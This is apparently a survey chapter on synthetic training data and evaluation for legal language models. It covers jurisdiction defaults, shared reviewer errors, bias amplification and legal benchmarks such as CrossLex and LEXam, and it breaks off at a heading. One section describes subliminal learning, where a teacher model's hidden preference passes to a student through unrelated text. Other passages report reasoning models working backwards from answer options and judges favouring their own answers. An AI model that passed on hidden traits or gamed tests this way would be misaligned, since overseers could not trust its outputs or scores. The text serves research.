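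Topics that the generator leaves out are hard to notice. SafeWorld's test questions came from the same collection of guidelines as its training questions, so a law that GPT-4-turbo left out was absent from both, and no test score could reveal the gap. Developers who work through a statute book section by section, as Bashir and colleagues did, avoid most of this problem, but they can instead generate cases that have no basis in the law. Hu and colleagues' procedure apparently produced "prohibited" cases even for provisions that prohibit nothing.

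### The legal system that fills the gaps

A realistic question usually raises some issue that a given statute doesn't cover. Sections 106 to 110 of the German Civil Code determine whether the 16-year-old's membership contract is valid, but not how long the seller has to sue for the fee. The usual period is three years in Germany and four in California for a written contract. If the prompt doesn't supply the period, the generator may use the one from the jurisdiction it defaults to.

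Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured such defaults in seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They wrote 60 short prompts on matters that depend on local rules, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming any country, statute or agency. Each model answered every prompt in English and in Chinese under three instructions, which gave 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator labelled each response with the country whose rules it assumed, if any. Wang and Suresh preferred a human annotator because an LLM judge could have the same default as the models under study. A second annotator relabelled 150 responses and agreed with the first on 83%.

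The shares below are percentages for all seven models together.

| Instruction | English prompts: US law | English prompts: several countries or none | Chinese prompts: Chinese law | Chinese prompts: several countries or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 71.7 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Answer directly and concisely | 25.2 | 73.3 | 45.2 | 53.1 |
| Give only one answer | 74.5 | 8.8 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

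Most English responses compared countries or stayed general when the models weren't told to give a single answer. Adding that instruction tripled the share that assumed US law, but it barely changed the Chinese share, which was already about half. All seven models leaned the same way in each language. With the instruction, the Chinese developers' models assumed US law for 81% of English prompts, compared with 70% for the American developers' models.

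The single-answer instruction is the closest of the three to data generation, because a developer usually wants one question with one definite answer. A developer who uses English prompts to generate examples for India or Canada, but forgets to name the country, should therefore expect a lot of American law. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 press report of Canadian accountants correcting AI tax guidance that had applied US rules. Al-Qaesm and colleagues had encountered a similar problem with Palestinian law.

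However, Wang and Suresh did not generate any training data. Their prompts deliberately omit the country, while developers of legal models normally name it and often supply the statute. The model's default country may then affect only the details that the statute leaves open, and nobody has measured how often it affects them. A response that assumed US law was not necessarily wrong, since no real user had a country in mind. The audit did not include German, which Germany shares with Austria and most of Switzerland.

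The audit also cannot identify what causes the defaults. Wang and Suresh suggest four possible causes: the mix of text in pre-training, human feedback, the translation of the prompts, and hidden instructions from the companies that run the models. Legal developers have used two of the audited models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-8B, as students. Across the three instructions, Llama assumed US law for 49% of the English prompts, and Qwen3-8B assumed Chinese law for 38% of the Chinese ones. A student can therefore have a default before it is trained on any synthetic examples, so a default found after training may not have come from the generator.

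### A national ban that India does not have

An assumption can also be about how a legal system is structured. To explain why SafeWorld needed regional guidelines, Yin and colleagues wrote that India's national law prohibits cow slaughter while some states, such as West Bengal, allow it. This claim is wrong, but it is a useful test case because it is plausible and widely believed. It was written as an illustration and may not match any entry in their database.

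India's constitution gives state legislatures exclusive power over the preservation of cattle. A government statement in Lok Sabha's *Protection/Preservation of Cattle* (2017), a record of the lower house of parliament, attributes this power to Article 246(3) and Entry 15 of the State List. Lok Sabha's *Cow Slaughter* (2003) quotes the entry, which begins "Preservation, protection and improvement of stock". Business Standard's *Upto states to enact laws on cow slaughter* (2019) reports that when a member of parliament asked whether cow slaughter was illegal throughout the country, a minister replied that it was up to the states to make such laws.

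The belief in a national ban may come from Article 48 of the constitution, which directs the state to work towards prohibiting the slaughter of cows and calves. Shankar IAS Parliament's *Legality of cow slaughter bans* (2025), a guide for civil-service candidates, lists the article among the directive principles. These are meant to guide legislators, and courts cannot enforce them as they would a statute.

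The states have used their power differently. According to a 2015 government count reported in Business Standard's *No law in 5 states, 1 UT to ban cow slaughter*, 24 states and five union territories banned or restricted the slaughter of cows, while Kerala and four north-eastern states had no such law. West Bengal also has restrictions. Its 1950 Act restricts the slaughter of animals under 14 years old, according to a Gujarati report by Akila News (2026), which adds that the state's chief minister has announced a stricter bill. Yin and colleagues' sentence therefore describes a national rule with state exceptions, when there are only state rules.

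If GPT-4-turbo had included the national ban in its guidelines, it might have presented the law of each permissive state as an exception to a ban that does not exist, because it wrote the regional guidelines from the national ones. The machine check would probably have passed the ban as "well-known". If the ban had stayed in the database, the better response in a training pair about a restaurant in Kerala would have warned the owner about national law, and a correct response without the warning could have been the worse one. In the test, a model would have lost marks for coverage if it correctly left out the ban.

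A dispute in Tamil Nadu illustrates another risk, that a generator presents one reading of a rule as settled. The Madras High Court ordered a statewide ban on cow slaughter. The state government replied that its 1958 Act regulates slaughter rather than banning it outright (Trivedi, *Tamil Nadu moves SC against Madras HC's statewide cow slaughter ban order*, 2026). India's Supreme Court suspended the order in July 2026 (Outlook India, *Tamil Nadu Cow Slaughter Case Explained*, 2026), but this was an interim decision that did not finally resolve the case (Hindustan Times, *Supreme Court stays Madras HC's cow slaughter ban order*, 2026).

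A generator given only the High Court's order could write that slaughter is illegal in Tamil Nadu, while one given only the Act could write that it is legal under certain conditions. Either answer would sound like settled law, and a student trained on hundreds of such answers would learn to present an open legal question as certain. General models are also biased towards certain readings. Wang and Suresh cite a 2024 study by Bignotti and Camassa, in which GPT-4 systematically favoured particular constitutional interpretations in difficult cases instead of reflecting the competing positions.

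### Errors that the reviewer shares

A reviewer model should catch such mistakes, but it helps much less if it has learned the same false beliefs as the generator. In a hypothetical case, a generator writes 1,000 examples, of which 100 (10%) are wrong, and the reviewer never rejects a correct one. If the reviewer catches 80 of the wrong examples, 920 examples remain and 20 of them (2.2%) are wrong. If it shares the generator's false beliefs and catches only 20, 980 remain and 80 of them (8.2%) are wrong.

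The remaining errors also differ in how they are spread across topics. The 20 that a good reviewer misses may be scattered over many topics, where correct examples of the same rules outnumber them. Shared errors tend to cluster. If all 80 concerned the same rule, and the data contained only 100 examples of it, four out of five of those examples would be wrong, which the overall error rate of 8.2% would not show.

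There is good evidence that language models do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their mistakes with trusted labels. They converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right in 91–93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

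These tests compared responses in general and did not check legal examples, and n_eff measures independent information, not accuracy. Still, the result gives developers reason to doubt that choosing a reviewer model from a second company is enough. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found more shared errors among models from the same developer, which would make changing companies worthwhile, but it also found more among accurate models. In the main test by Hossain and colleagues, however, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

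### What the judge rewards

Developers use LLM judges' scores to choose between versions of a student, and in reinforcement learning the scores can serve directly as the reward. If a judge defaults to the same country's law as the generator, it may give full marks to a fluent answer that rests on the wrong law. Giving the judge a reference answer leaves it less room to apply its own assumptions, but any error in the reference can then make the mark wrong. In SafeWorld, GPT-4-turbo drafted the guidelines, helped to check them and graded the answers, so the same misconception could have affected all three stages.

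A reward can also have a stronger effect than an example. Supervised fine-tuning moves the student towards the proportions in its training data. In reinforcement learning, the better-rewarded answer keeps getting more likely until the penalty for moving away from the reference copy stops it. In theory, the rise stops once the odds of that answer have been multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a student gives a Californian answer 60% of the time and a German one 40%, and the judge scores the Californian answer 0.2 points higher. With β = 0.1, the odds of the Californian answer rise from 1.5 to about 11, and its share rises from 60% to 92%.

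### Inheriting a bias and amplifying it

A student inherits a bias if, after training, it makes the generator's wrong choice about as often as that choice appears in the generator's examples, and amplifies the bias if it makes that choice more often. To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure, on comparable questions, how often the student made the wrong choice before training, how often the choice appears in the examples, and how often the student makes it after training.

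In a second worked illustration, again with invented numbers, a generator writes examples about minors' contracts in Germany. It uses the Californian rule in 60% of them and the German rule in 40%, and nothing in the questions predicts which. If p is the probability that the student gives to the Californian rule, supervised fine-tuning minimises

L = −[0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)]

The training loss is lowest when the student gives Californian answers a probability of 0.6, so the trained student inherits the generator's proportions exactly. The share of Californian answers that users see then depends on how the student selects an answer. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, 60% will be Californian. If it always picks the most likely answer, as many systems do when they need consistent output, all of them will be.

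Many systems choose a point between these extremes with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the odds of the Californian answer become (0.6/0.4)^(1/T), so its share is 69% at T = 0.5 and 98% at T = 0.1, the temperature in Wang and Suresh's audit. The audit's percentages therefore mostly reflect the share of prompts for which American or Chinese law was the likeliest answer. They do not measure how often a generator at a higher temperature would choose that law for any one prompt.

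The same mechanism can remove errors, which is one way a student can outperform its generator. If the generator used the Californian rule in only 40% of the examples, a student that took its likeliest answer would never use it. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a study of how teachers' errors pass to students, notes that imitation can filter out noise, but that a student can inherit a persistent error even from abundant data. The illustration also assumes that the questions give no clue to which rule the generator used. If the generator used Californian law for online purchases and German law for shop purchases, the student could learn that pattern and reproduce the 60% share at any temperature.

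### Experiments on repeated training

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, studied gender and cultural bias by having Llama 3.1 write deliberately biased examples, then training the same model on a mix of these and real examples. The generated share ranged from 0% to 50%. When the student had to identify people's professions from short biographies, its accuracy rose for men and fell for women. On tasks with little connection to the bias, a generated share of 10% or 20% often improved the results, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy might have thought the data helped. Over repeated rounds, the harm grew and eventually reached the majority groups too.

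Li and colleagues also included a neutral version, in which the prompts neither mentioned gender nor asked for balance. This version produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations. A prompt that names no country is only analogous, but the result suggests that leaving an attribute unspecified does not make a generator neutral about it.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with half a billion weights on 27,752 biographies written by people. In each of five further rounds, the model continued the openings of real biographies and then trained on the results. An index of the difference in how well it recognised men's and women's professions rose from 13.18 to 15.84 after one round and 19.38 after five. When each round started again from an earlier version of the model, the index ended at 17.92. The index also moved up and down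 between rounds. In a variant where the model wrote whole biographies from sample texts, it finished close to where it had begun.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of decline appear. The first round supports this, because the score on the general knowledge test MMLU barely changed. But by the fifth round the score had fallen from 42.1% to 32.1%, so the model was showing both bias and decline. Perplexity improved throughout, but they measured it on the model's own latest text, which would naturally become easier for the model to predict. A falling training loss therefore gives a legal developer no evidence that bias is falling. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that a smaller student may also exaggerate the bias that remains in a teacher after the developer has tried to remove it.

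In work first released in 2023 and published in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, can suffer model collapse, in which unlikely events disappear from the output first and the output then drifts away from the original data. In a 2024 follow-up to the 2023 version, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping real data in the mixture can prevent or reduce this. For a legal project that trains a student once and also uses real statutes and judgments, the early loss of rare cases is therefore more relevant than collapse over many generations, since a single round of generation can already omit unusual rules.

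| Condition | Typical legal fine-tuning | Li and colleagues | Proskurina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and student | Usually different models | Same model | Same model |
| Rounds | Usually one | One, then several | Five |
| Real text in training | Often, in an earlier stage or mixed in | 50% to 100% | First stage, then only as openings |
| What could go wrong | A wrong or foreign rule | Gender and cultural bias | Gender bias |

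The results after one round most closely match legal practice, and they also show the smaller effects. No published study appears to have measured directly whether a student amplifies a generator's legal errors or its default assumption about jurisdiction. Evidence from other fields makes amplification plausible but gives no basis for estimating how large it would be in law.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

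Wrong rules are visible in the training examples, but a student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

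Paraphrases are closer to legal training data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A judge discarded every paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning, and a filter removed words linked to the animal. They then trained a second copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. When the first model had been told to love dolphins, the second chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effect was 11 points for eagles, under three for elephants and wolves, and not clearly present for owls. The dolphin effect was almost as strong when the sentences insulted dolphins.

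If a generator's tendency to assume a particular jurisdiction spreads the way a fondness for dolphins does in subliminal learning, the generator could pass it on while rewording a German statute perfectly, and a reviewer that compared meanings would not detect it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and other results suggest that the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13% with no instruction. The effect also depended on the LoRA rank, disappeared when training adjusted every weight, and did not appear in Llama 3.1.

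Two other studies narrow these conclusions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the paraphrase effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which matches one of the students in the German-law study in size and family. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer in a small model even when they adjusted every weight.

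Tang and colleagues also tested different pairings of teacher and student. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students ended with a stronger preference than any untreated comparison student, with a typical increase of 35 points. With Pythia models of different sizes, this happened in 18% of the runs, with a typical increase of two points. With models of different designs, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. A project in which GPT-4 writes data for Llama or Gemma therefore has a relatively low risk. The risk is greater when a model writes its own training data, as in the experiment on driving ages. LegalOne, in which a large Qwen3 model reworded texts for smaller ones, probably falls in between.

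### Which remedies work against which errors

The most direct way to correct a missing or foreign rule is to include the source text in the prompt. Entry 15 would have contradicted the Indian ban, and the relevant limitation rule would have filled the gap in the German example. The developer still has to find the right provision and confirm that it is in force. Naming the jurisdiction in every generated question also helps, because it guides the generator and helps the student learn to connect the rule with the place.

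Using several generators helps against scattered errors, because different models seldom invent the same wrong section number, but it helps much less when the models share a default assumption. All seven models in the audit leaned towards US law in English, so a mixture of American and Chinese generators would have done so too. Hossain and colleagues found that combining leading models with weaker open ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right less often than that of three leading models alone (91.5% of cases against 93.3%). Disagreement between models may be most useful for choosing which examples a person should read.

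The reviewer should ideally be a lawyer from the jurisdiction. SafeWorld's annotators were local people hired through an online marketplace, who can judge a custom from experience but usually not a statute. Having lawyers read every example is too expensive, and a random sample can miss rare errors. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including an error found in 1% of the examples, but an error found in 0.1% requires a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling within each area of law is more efficient, as is reading more examples where models give different answers, where the rule is a broad general clause, or where the answer goes beyond the supplied text.

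Real cases bring in facts and outcomes that no generator chose, which is why LegalOne's LEAD process starts from judgments. They also help preserve rare situations, but only those that reach a court, and a dispute over a teenager's monthly membership seldom does. Real text can also add bias. In the experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, training on human-written biographies raised the gender index from 10.32 to 13.18 before the model generated any text. Nor does mixing in real data correct wrong synthetic examples. Li and colleagues tried marking generated examples with a warning, masking words that identify a group, and training the student to match the distribution of real text. Each helped in some settings, but none worked across all tasks and types of bias.

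An audit of defaults can detect a change in which country's law the student assumes, which none of these checks reveals. Wang and Suresh published their 60 prompts, so a developer could put them to the generator and to the student before and after training. For a German project, the prompts would need a German version, and the annotators would have to distinguish German law from Austrian and Swiss law. With 60 prompts, a measured share of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the audit would detect only large shifts. To find out whether the generator caused a shift, the developer could train two copies of the student on the same statutes, with examples from different generators. The developer also has to decide which default to aim for, because a student trained only on German examples may stop assuming American law and start assuming German law for everyone, including a parent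 in Vienna.

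## Measuring whether a model applies the right country's law

If a parent asks about a 16-year-old's monthly membership in Munich, a student model trained on German examples may apply Californian law, misapply the correct German section, or reach the right result but cite a section that does not support it. Each of the usual measures catches only some of these errors.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
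|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Whether the model recognises the right conclusion | Whether it could reach that conclusion without the options |
| Marks for open answers | Reasoning, exceptions and application to the facts | Errors that the judge doesn't notice or shares |
| Citation accuracy | Whether the answer names the expected provisions | Whether the conclusion follows from them |
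| Choice of jurisdiction | Whether the model uses the right legal system | Whether it applies that system's law correctly |

Most legal benchmarks use one or two of these measures and fix the jurisdiction in advance. CrossLex, the source of the membership example, presents the same facts under three legal systems and scores both answers and citations.

### The same facts under three laws

Yang and colleagues designed CrossLex to test jurisdiction binding, or assigning each legal conclusion to the legal system it belongs to. They chose 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law that arise in China, California and Germany alike. For each issue, they recorded the rule in each jurisdiction, its usual outcome and the authorities that establish it. They also listed which facts could vary and which words would reveal the jurisdiction. Each issue has seven versions of its facts,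 for a total of 385 fact groups.

The model Qwen3.6-Plus turned the fact groups into questions with right and wrong options. The wrong options follow templates for typical mistakes, such as reversing an outcome or attributing one jurisdiction's rule to another. After filtering and review, 6,149 questions of three types remained.

A single-jurisdiction question asks for the conclusion under one named legal system. In a combination question, the model picks from complete sets of three conclusions, such as "valid if ratified in China, voidable in California, ineffective without approval in Germany". In a matching question, the model assigns a conclusion from a pool to each jurisdiction. The answer counts as correct only if all three assignments are right.

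All three types name the jurisdictions, so CrossLex tests whether a model can keep the three systems apart, but not whether it would choose German law for a user in Munich who did not mention Germany. It also covers only issues with a counterpart in every system, which leaves out some of the deeper differences between them.

### Scoring an answer together with its sources

For citation grounding, which means supporting a conclusion with the legal sources that establish it, the benchmark converts every citation to a standard identifier and compares the model's list with a reference list. The score for one question is

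F1 = 2 × (matching citations) / (citations given + citations required)

Grounded Joint then combines this score with the answer:

GJ = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷ = y] × F1

Here N is the number of questions, ŷ is the model's answer, and y is the correct answer. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reference list for the Munich membership contains sections 107 and 108 of the German Civil Code. A model correctly answers that the contract needs the parents' approval, but cites sections 108 and 110. Only section 108 matches, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, and the question adds 0.5 to the total. If the model had cited sections 107 and 108 but concluded that the contract was binding, it would have scored 0.

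The example also shows a weakness of the measure. Section 110 is the pocket-money rule, and a careful lawyer might well mention it to explain why it does not help the seller, but the formula scores it the same as an invented section. A low citation score can therefore mean false citations, missing ones, or relevant ones that the reference list lacks. The formula also does not check whether a cited section says what the model claims. *CLaw* (2025) tests that more directly by having models recall the text of Chinese statutes, divided into 64,849 entries down to the subparagraph.

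### The results

The table gives test results for seven large models and one small one, none of them trained on CrossLex. All figures are percentages, and the last column averages Grounded Joint over the three question types.

| Model | Single jurisdiction | Combination | Matching | Citation F1 (single / combination / matching) | Grounded Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 60.0 / 39.3 / 18.7 | 38.2 |
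| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 60.6 / 52.1 / 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 46.1 / 49.7 / 24.4 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 60.6 / 49.8 / 48.2 | 47.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 67.9 / 46.5 / 50.1 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 86.6 | 30.4 | 55.0 / 41.2 / 27.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 52.2 / 29.7 / 25.8 | 29.3 |
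| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 89.2 | 12.1 | 50.3 / 24.6 / 18.7 | 23.4 |

On single-jurisdiction and combination questions, every model in the table scored far lower on citations than on answers. The best citation score on single-jurisdiction questions was 67.9%, from GLM-5.2, which chose the right conclusion 97.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues call this difference the grounding gap. They describe the drop in scores from single-jurisdiction to matching questions as a binding gap, in which models identify the right conclusions but attach them to the wrong legal systems.

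Scores fall partly because a matching question requires three correct assignments at once. Claude Opus 4.8 assigned the right conclusion to China in 91.8% of matching questions, to California in 95.3% and to Germany in 95.5%. These figures are only two to seven points below its single-jurisdiction scores, but it got all three right in 86.9% of questions. The much larger falls for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro need another explanation.

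### Confused models or unreadable answers

A model that confuses two legal systems, for example by swapping the Chinese and German conclusions, usually still gets the third right. Llama 3.3 shows this pattern, scoring 77.8% for California, 66.0% for Germany and 42.4% for China, but getting all three right only 27.6% of the time.

GPT-5.6 scored between 46.6% and 50.7% on each jurisdiction and 43.7% on all three together, so it usually got either all three right or all three wrong. If all the columns cover the same questions, readers can use the published scores to calculate limits on how often a model missed all three. They can also calculate the average citation score on wrong answers, because Grounded Joint counts only the citations in right answers.

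| Model | All three right | All three wrong | Citation F1 when the answer is right | Citation F1 when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 43.7 | 42–49 | 37 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 48–54 | 53 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.4 | 28–49 | 47 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.9 | 0–2 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 71.8 | 0–4 | 48 | 48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7 | 0–7 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.6 | 0–21 | 29 | 25 |

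When Claude, Qwen or GLM matched conclusions to the wrong jurisdictions, they still cited the expected sources about as well as usual, which is consistent with having learned the law but mixing up the labels. The wrong answers of GPT-5.6 and Gemini contained almost no expected citations. Many of these answers were probably empty, cut off, or in a form the scoring program could not read, since a model is unlikely to fail to recall the relevant statutes only on the questions where it also misses all three jurisdictions.

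The way Yang and colleagues selected the questions supports the same conclusion. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer without seeing the answer key, and legal reviewers then checked it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro must therefore have answered almost every matching question correctly. Their direct successors failed more than half of the same kind of question, while Claude, whose maker had no model in the filter, did well. Although a new version can be worse at something, three companies' models are unlikely to have all lost the same ability at once.

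If every answer with all three jurisdictions wrong was unreadable, GPT-5.6 correctly matched between 76% and 86% of the readable ones and Gemini between 78% and 88%, both close to Claude's score. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues do not report how many answers the program failed to read. They could settle it by publishing the raw answers or repeating the matching questions in a simpler format. Until then, the 43.7% figure is poor evidence that GPT-5.6 confuses legal systems. The binding gap looks real for Llama and the smaller models, and modest for Claude.

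*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a scoring fault of this size in an earlier release of the benchmark, which asked models to name the form of Czech court decisions. The scoring program expected labels without accents, such as "usneseni", so it marked five of the seven models wrong for writing the correct Czech, "usnesení". The reported scores ranged from 0.3% to 74.8%, and the corrected ones range from 69.8% to 93.1%. The fault had also ranked the wrong model first and led to a false finding that models could not understand the Czech labels without examples. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) examines similar inconsistencies in multiple-choice tests generally.

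### What the three-model filter keeps

The same filter inflates the other scores. If three strong models disagreed on a question, Yang and colleagues rejected it or sent it back to be rewritten. Some of those questions were surely faulty, but others must have been hard or involved unsettled law. Scores of 98% to 100% on single-jurisdiction questions therefore show that current models can answer questions that similar models had already answered. They are weak evidence of how often a model would be right on an unfiltered question from a client.

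The filter could also let through an error that all three models share. The double legal review reduces that risk considerably, especially because disagreements are resolved by checking the official sources. Most of the training sets in earlier sections had weaker protection.

The three filtering models also had to give citations consistent with the reference sources, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's citation score was only 46.1% on single-jurisdiction questions. The filter may have accepted partial matches, while the final score required the full list. If so, the grounding gap would partly reflect a strict reference list, and a lawyer would need to read a sample of the unmatched citations to find out how many were wrong.

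### Retrieval and training on CrossLex

One of the two remedies Yang and colleagues tried was retrieval. Their system identified the jurisdiction, searched its laws and added the results to the prompt. The search used BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. Retrieval improved the choice of answers in some settings, but the gains in Grounded Joint were limited. Keyword search is at a disadvantage here because the three bodies of law use different languages and legal terms. A better search system might help more, so the result does not show that retrieval in general is a weak remedy.

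The paper also reports fine-tuning small models on the CrossLex training questions with LoRA. Citation quality and Grounded Joint rose substantially while answer accuracy stayed high, and some small models approached or overtook much larger ones, especially on citations. The paper shows the size of these changes only in a chart, without figures in the text.

The training questions were partly synthetic. A model wrote the wording and the wrong options, while the rules and citations came from official sources. This approach is sensible and resembles LegalOne's, which uses statutes and court decisions to supply the right answers.

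However, the test probably overstates what the students learned. Yang and colleagues kept each fact group entirely within the training, validation or test set, so no test story appeared in training. But each issue has seven fact groups, and 70% of the groups were used for training, so the training set had about five versions of nearly every issue. The sources depend on the issue and change little, if at all, between versions of the facts. A student could therefore raise its citation score by memorising 165 short lists of sources, one for each of the 55 issues in each jurisdiction. That would help only users with questions on those issues. Holding out whole issues, as Bashir and colleagues held out whole sections of the German code, would show whether the student could find sources for issues it had not seen in training.

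### What the options and the documents give away

Another oddity is that small models did better on the combination questions than on single-jurisdiction questions. Qwen3-8B chose the right German conclusion in 57.1% of single-jurisdiction questions, so it would be expected to get all three conclusions right in at most about 57% of combination questions, or 49% if its errors were independent. It scored 89.2%, probably because a model can eliminate a combination by spotting one wrong part. If it knows that Californian law makes the contract voidable, it can discard every option that says otherwise without knowing any German law.

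Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) measured how much eliminating answer options helps models on *LEXam*, a benchmark of 7,537 questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, covering Swiss, European and international law. For one experiment, they used 385 questions in which the model had to pick the option that correctly sorted five statements into true and false. They kept the statements the same and varied the number of options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% with four options and 35.6% with 32.

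Guessing would give 25% with four options and 3% with 32. After a standard correction for guessing, the score still falls sharply, from 58% to 34%. Five statements allow exactly 32 combinations, so the 32-option version requires the model to judge every statement. A model that judged each one correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 35% of the questions right. With four options, it can often find the answer by judging only one or two statements correctly. Both scores are valid, but only the 32-option version resembles a client's question, which comes without options.

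Models can beat chance on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four options for each of 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian judges' exam. It chose correctly 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, found that models trained to reason are especially good at working backwards from the options. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably prevent this.

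Benchmarks that use real court decisions have a related problem. *Multi-Legal-Bench* uses the same tasks for decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, with labels from the courts' own databases. The tasks include identifying the type of court, the form of the decision and its subject area. A decision often states these things in its opening lines, so Ovcharov wrote a simple keyword search to find them. It identified the form of Dutch decisions with 96% accuracy and the type of French court with 84% accuracy. Always giving the most common answer would score 50% and 33%, respectively.

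Ovcharov then hid the label words and retested nine models on the six affected tasks. Eight lost accuracy significantly on most of these tasks. Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on Dutch decisions, little better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed, with one significant drop of 4.2 points. The visible labels had also concealed differences between the models. On the Dutch task, the gap between the best and worst models grew from less than one point to almost 48 points after masking.

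This kind of coverage across countries does little to test whether models can apply foreign law, since a model can recognise a Dutch advisory opinion without knowing what Dutch law requires. The task closest to legal judgment is predicting the outcome of French cases from the facts. The best model scored 44.2%, while always giving the most common outcome would score 32%. Even this task is odd, because most of these decisions come from France's highest ordinary court, the Cour de cassation, which reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not decide the facts again.

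### How far LLM judges agree with lawyers

Open-ended questions avoid the problems of multiple choice, but grading the answers takes judgment. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) points out that scores based on word overlap may not capture whether an argument is legally sound. Most projects therefore use an LLM judge.

Fan and colleagues made one of the more careful attempts to check such judges. Three Swiss legal experts independently marked 50 answers from 0 to 10, comparing each with a professor's model answer. The experts' marks differed by 1.95 points on average. The researchers then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B mark the same answers and took the lowest of the three marks, since models tend to be too generous. They compared this combined judge with each expert in turn, checking whose mark was closer to the average of the other two experts' marks.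 The judge's mark was closer for 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers in the three comparisons.

That is good evidence that the judge was about as reliable as a single expert, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds. Fan and colleagues also tried giving every answer the same mark. A constant 3 out of 10 came closer than the expert in 50.7% of comparisons, because one person's marks vary and a middling mark is rarely far off. The combined judge's 71% should be compared with that baseline. By the same measure, Qwen3-32B alone reached 52.7% and DeepSeek-V3 57.3%, so neither was much better than a constant mark. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 78%.

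The judges in this test also had the professor's reference answer. One published question asks whether the Swiss statute on private international law governs an arbitration clause when both parties to the proceedings live in Switzerland and a third party to the contract lives in France. The model confidently answered yes and cited Article 193. According to the reference answer, the relevant provision is Article 176, and Switzerland's highest court takes the view that the statute does not apply. The LLM judge gave the model's answer 0.2 out of 1, but its explanation wrongly described Article 193 as the provision on foreign awards, which is Article 194. The reference answer enabled the judge to give a reasonable mark without reliable knowledge of the statute. Without it, the judge might have found the model's confident answer convincing.

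Some newer benchmarks give the judge a detailed list of criteria for each question instead of a single reference answer. Examples are *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues), which covers practical legal work. These criteria can show which part of an answer failed, but whoever writes them must still get the local law right.

Fan and colleagues also report that judges favour their own answers and those of related models. The clearest case is Qwen3-32B, which gave its own answers an average of 56.7 out of 100, while the other two judges gave them 45.6 and 44.9. But its scores exceeded the other judges' by even more for a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, which it gave 51.7 and they gave 35.4 and 39.2. It may therefore mark weak answers leniently, whichever model wrote them. The choice of judge can still change a ranking. GPT-4o ranked Gemini 2.5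 Pro above GPT-5, while the other two judges ranked GPT-5 higher.

### When the lawyers disagree

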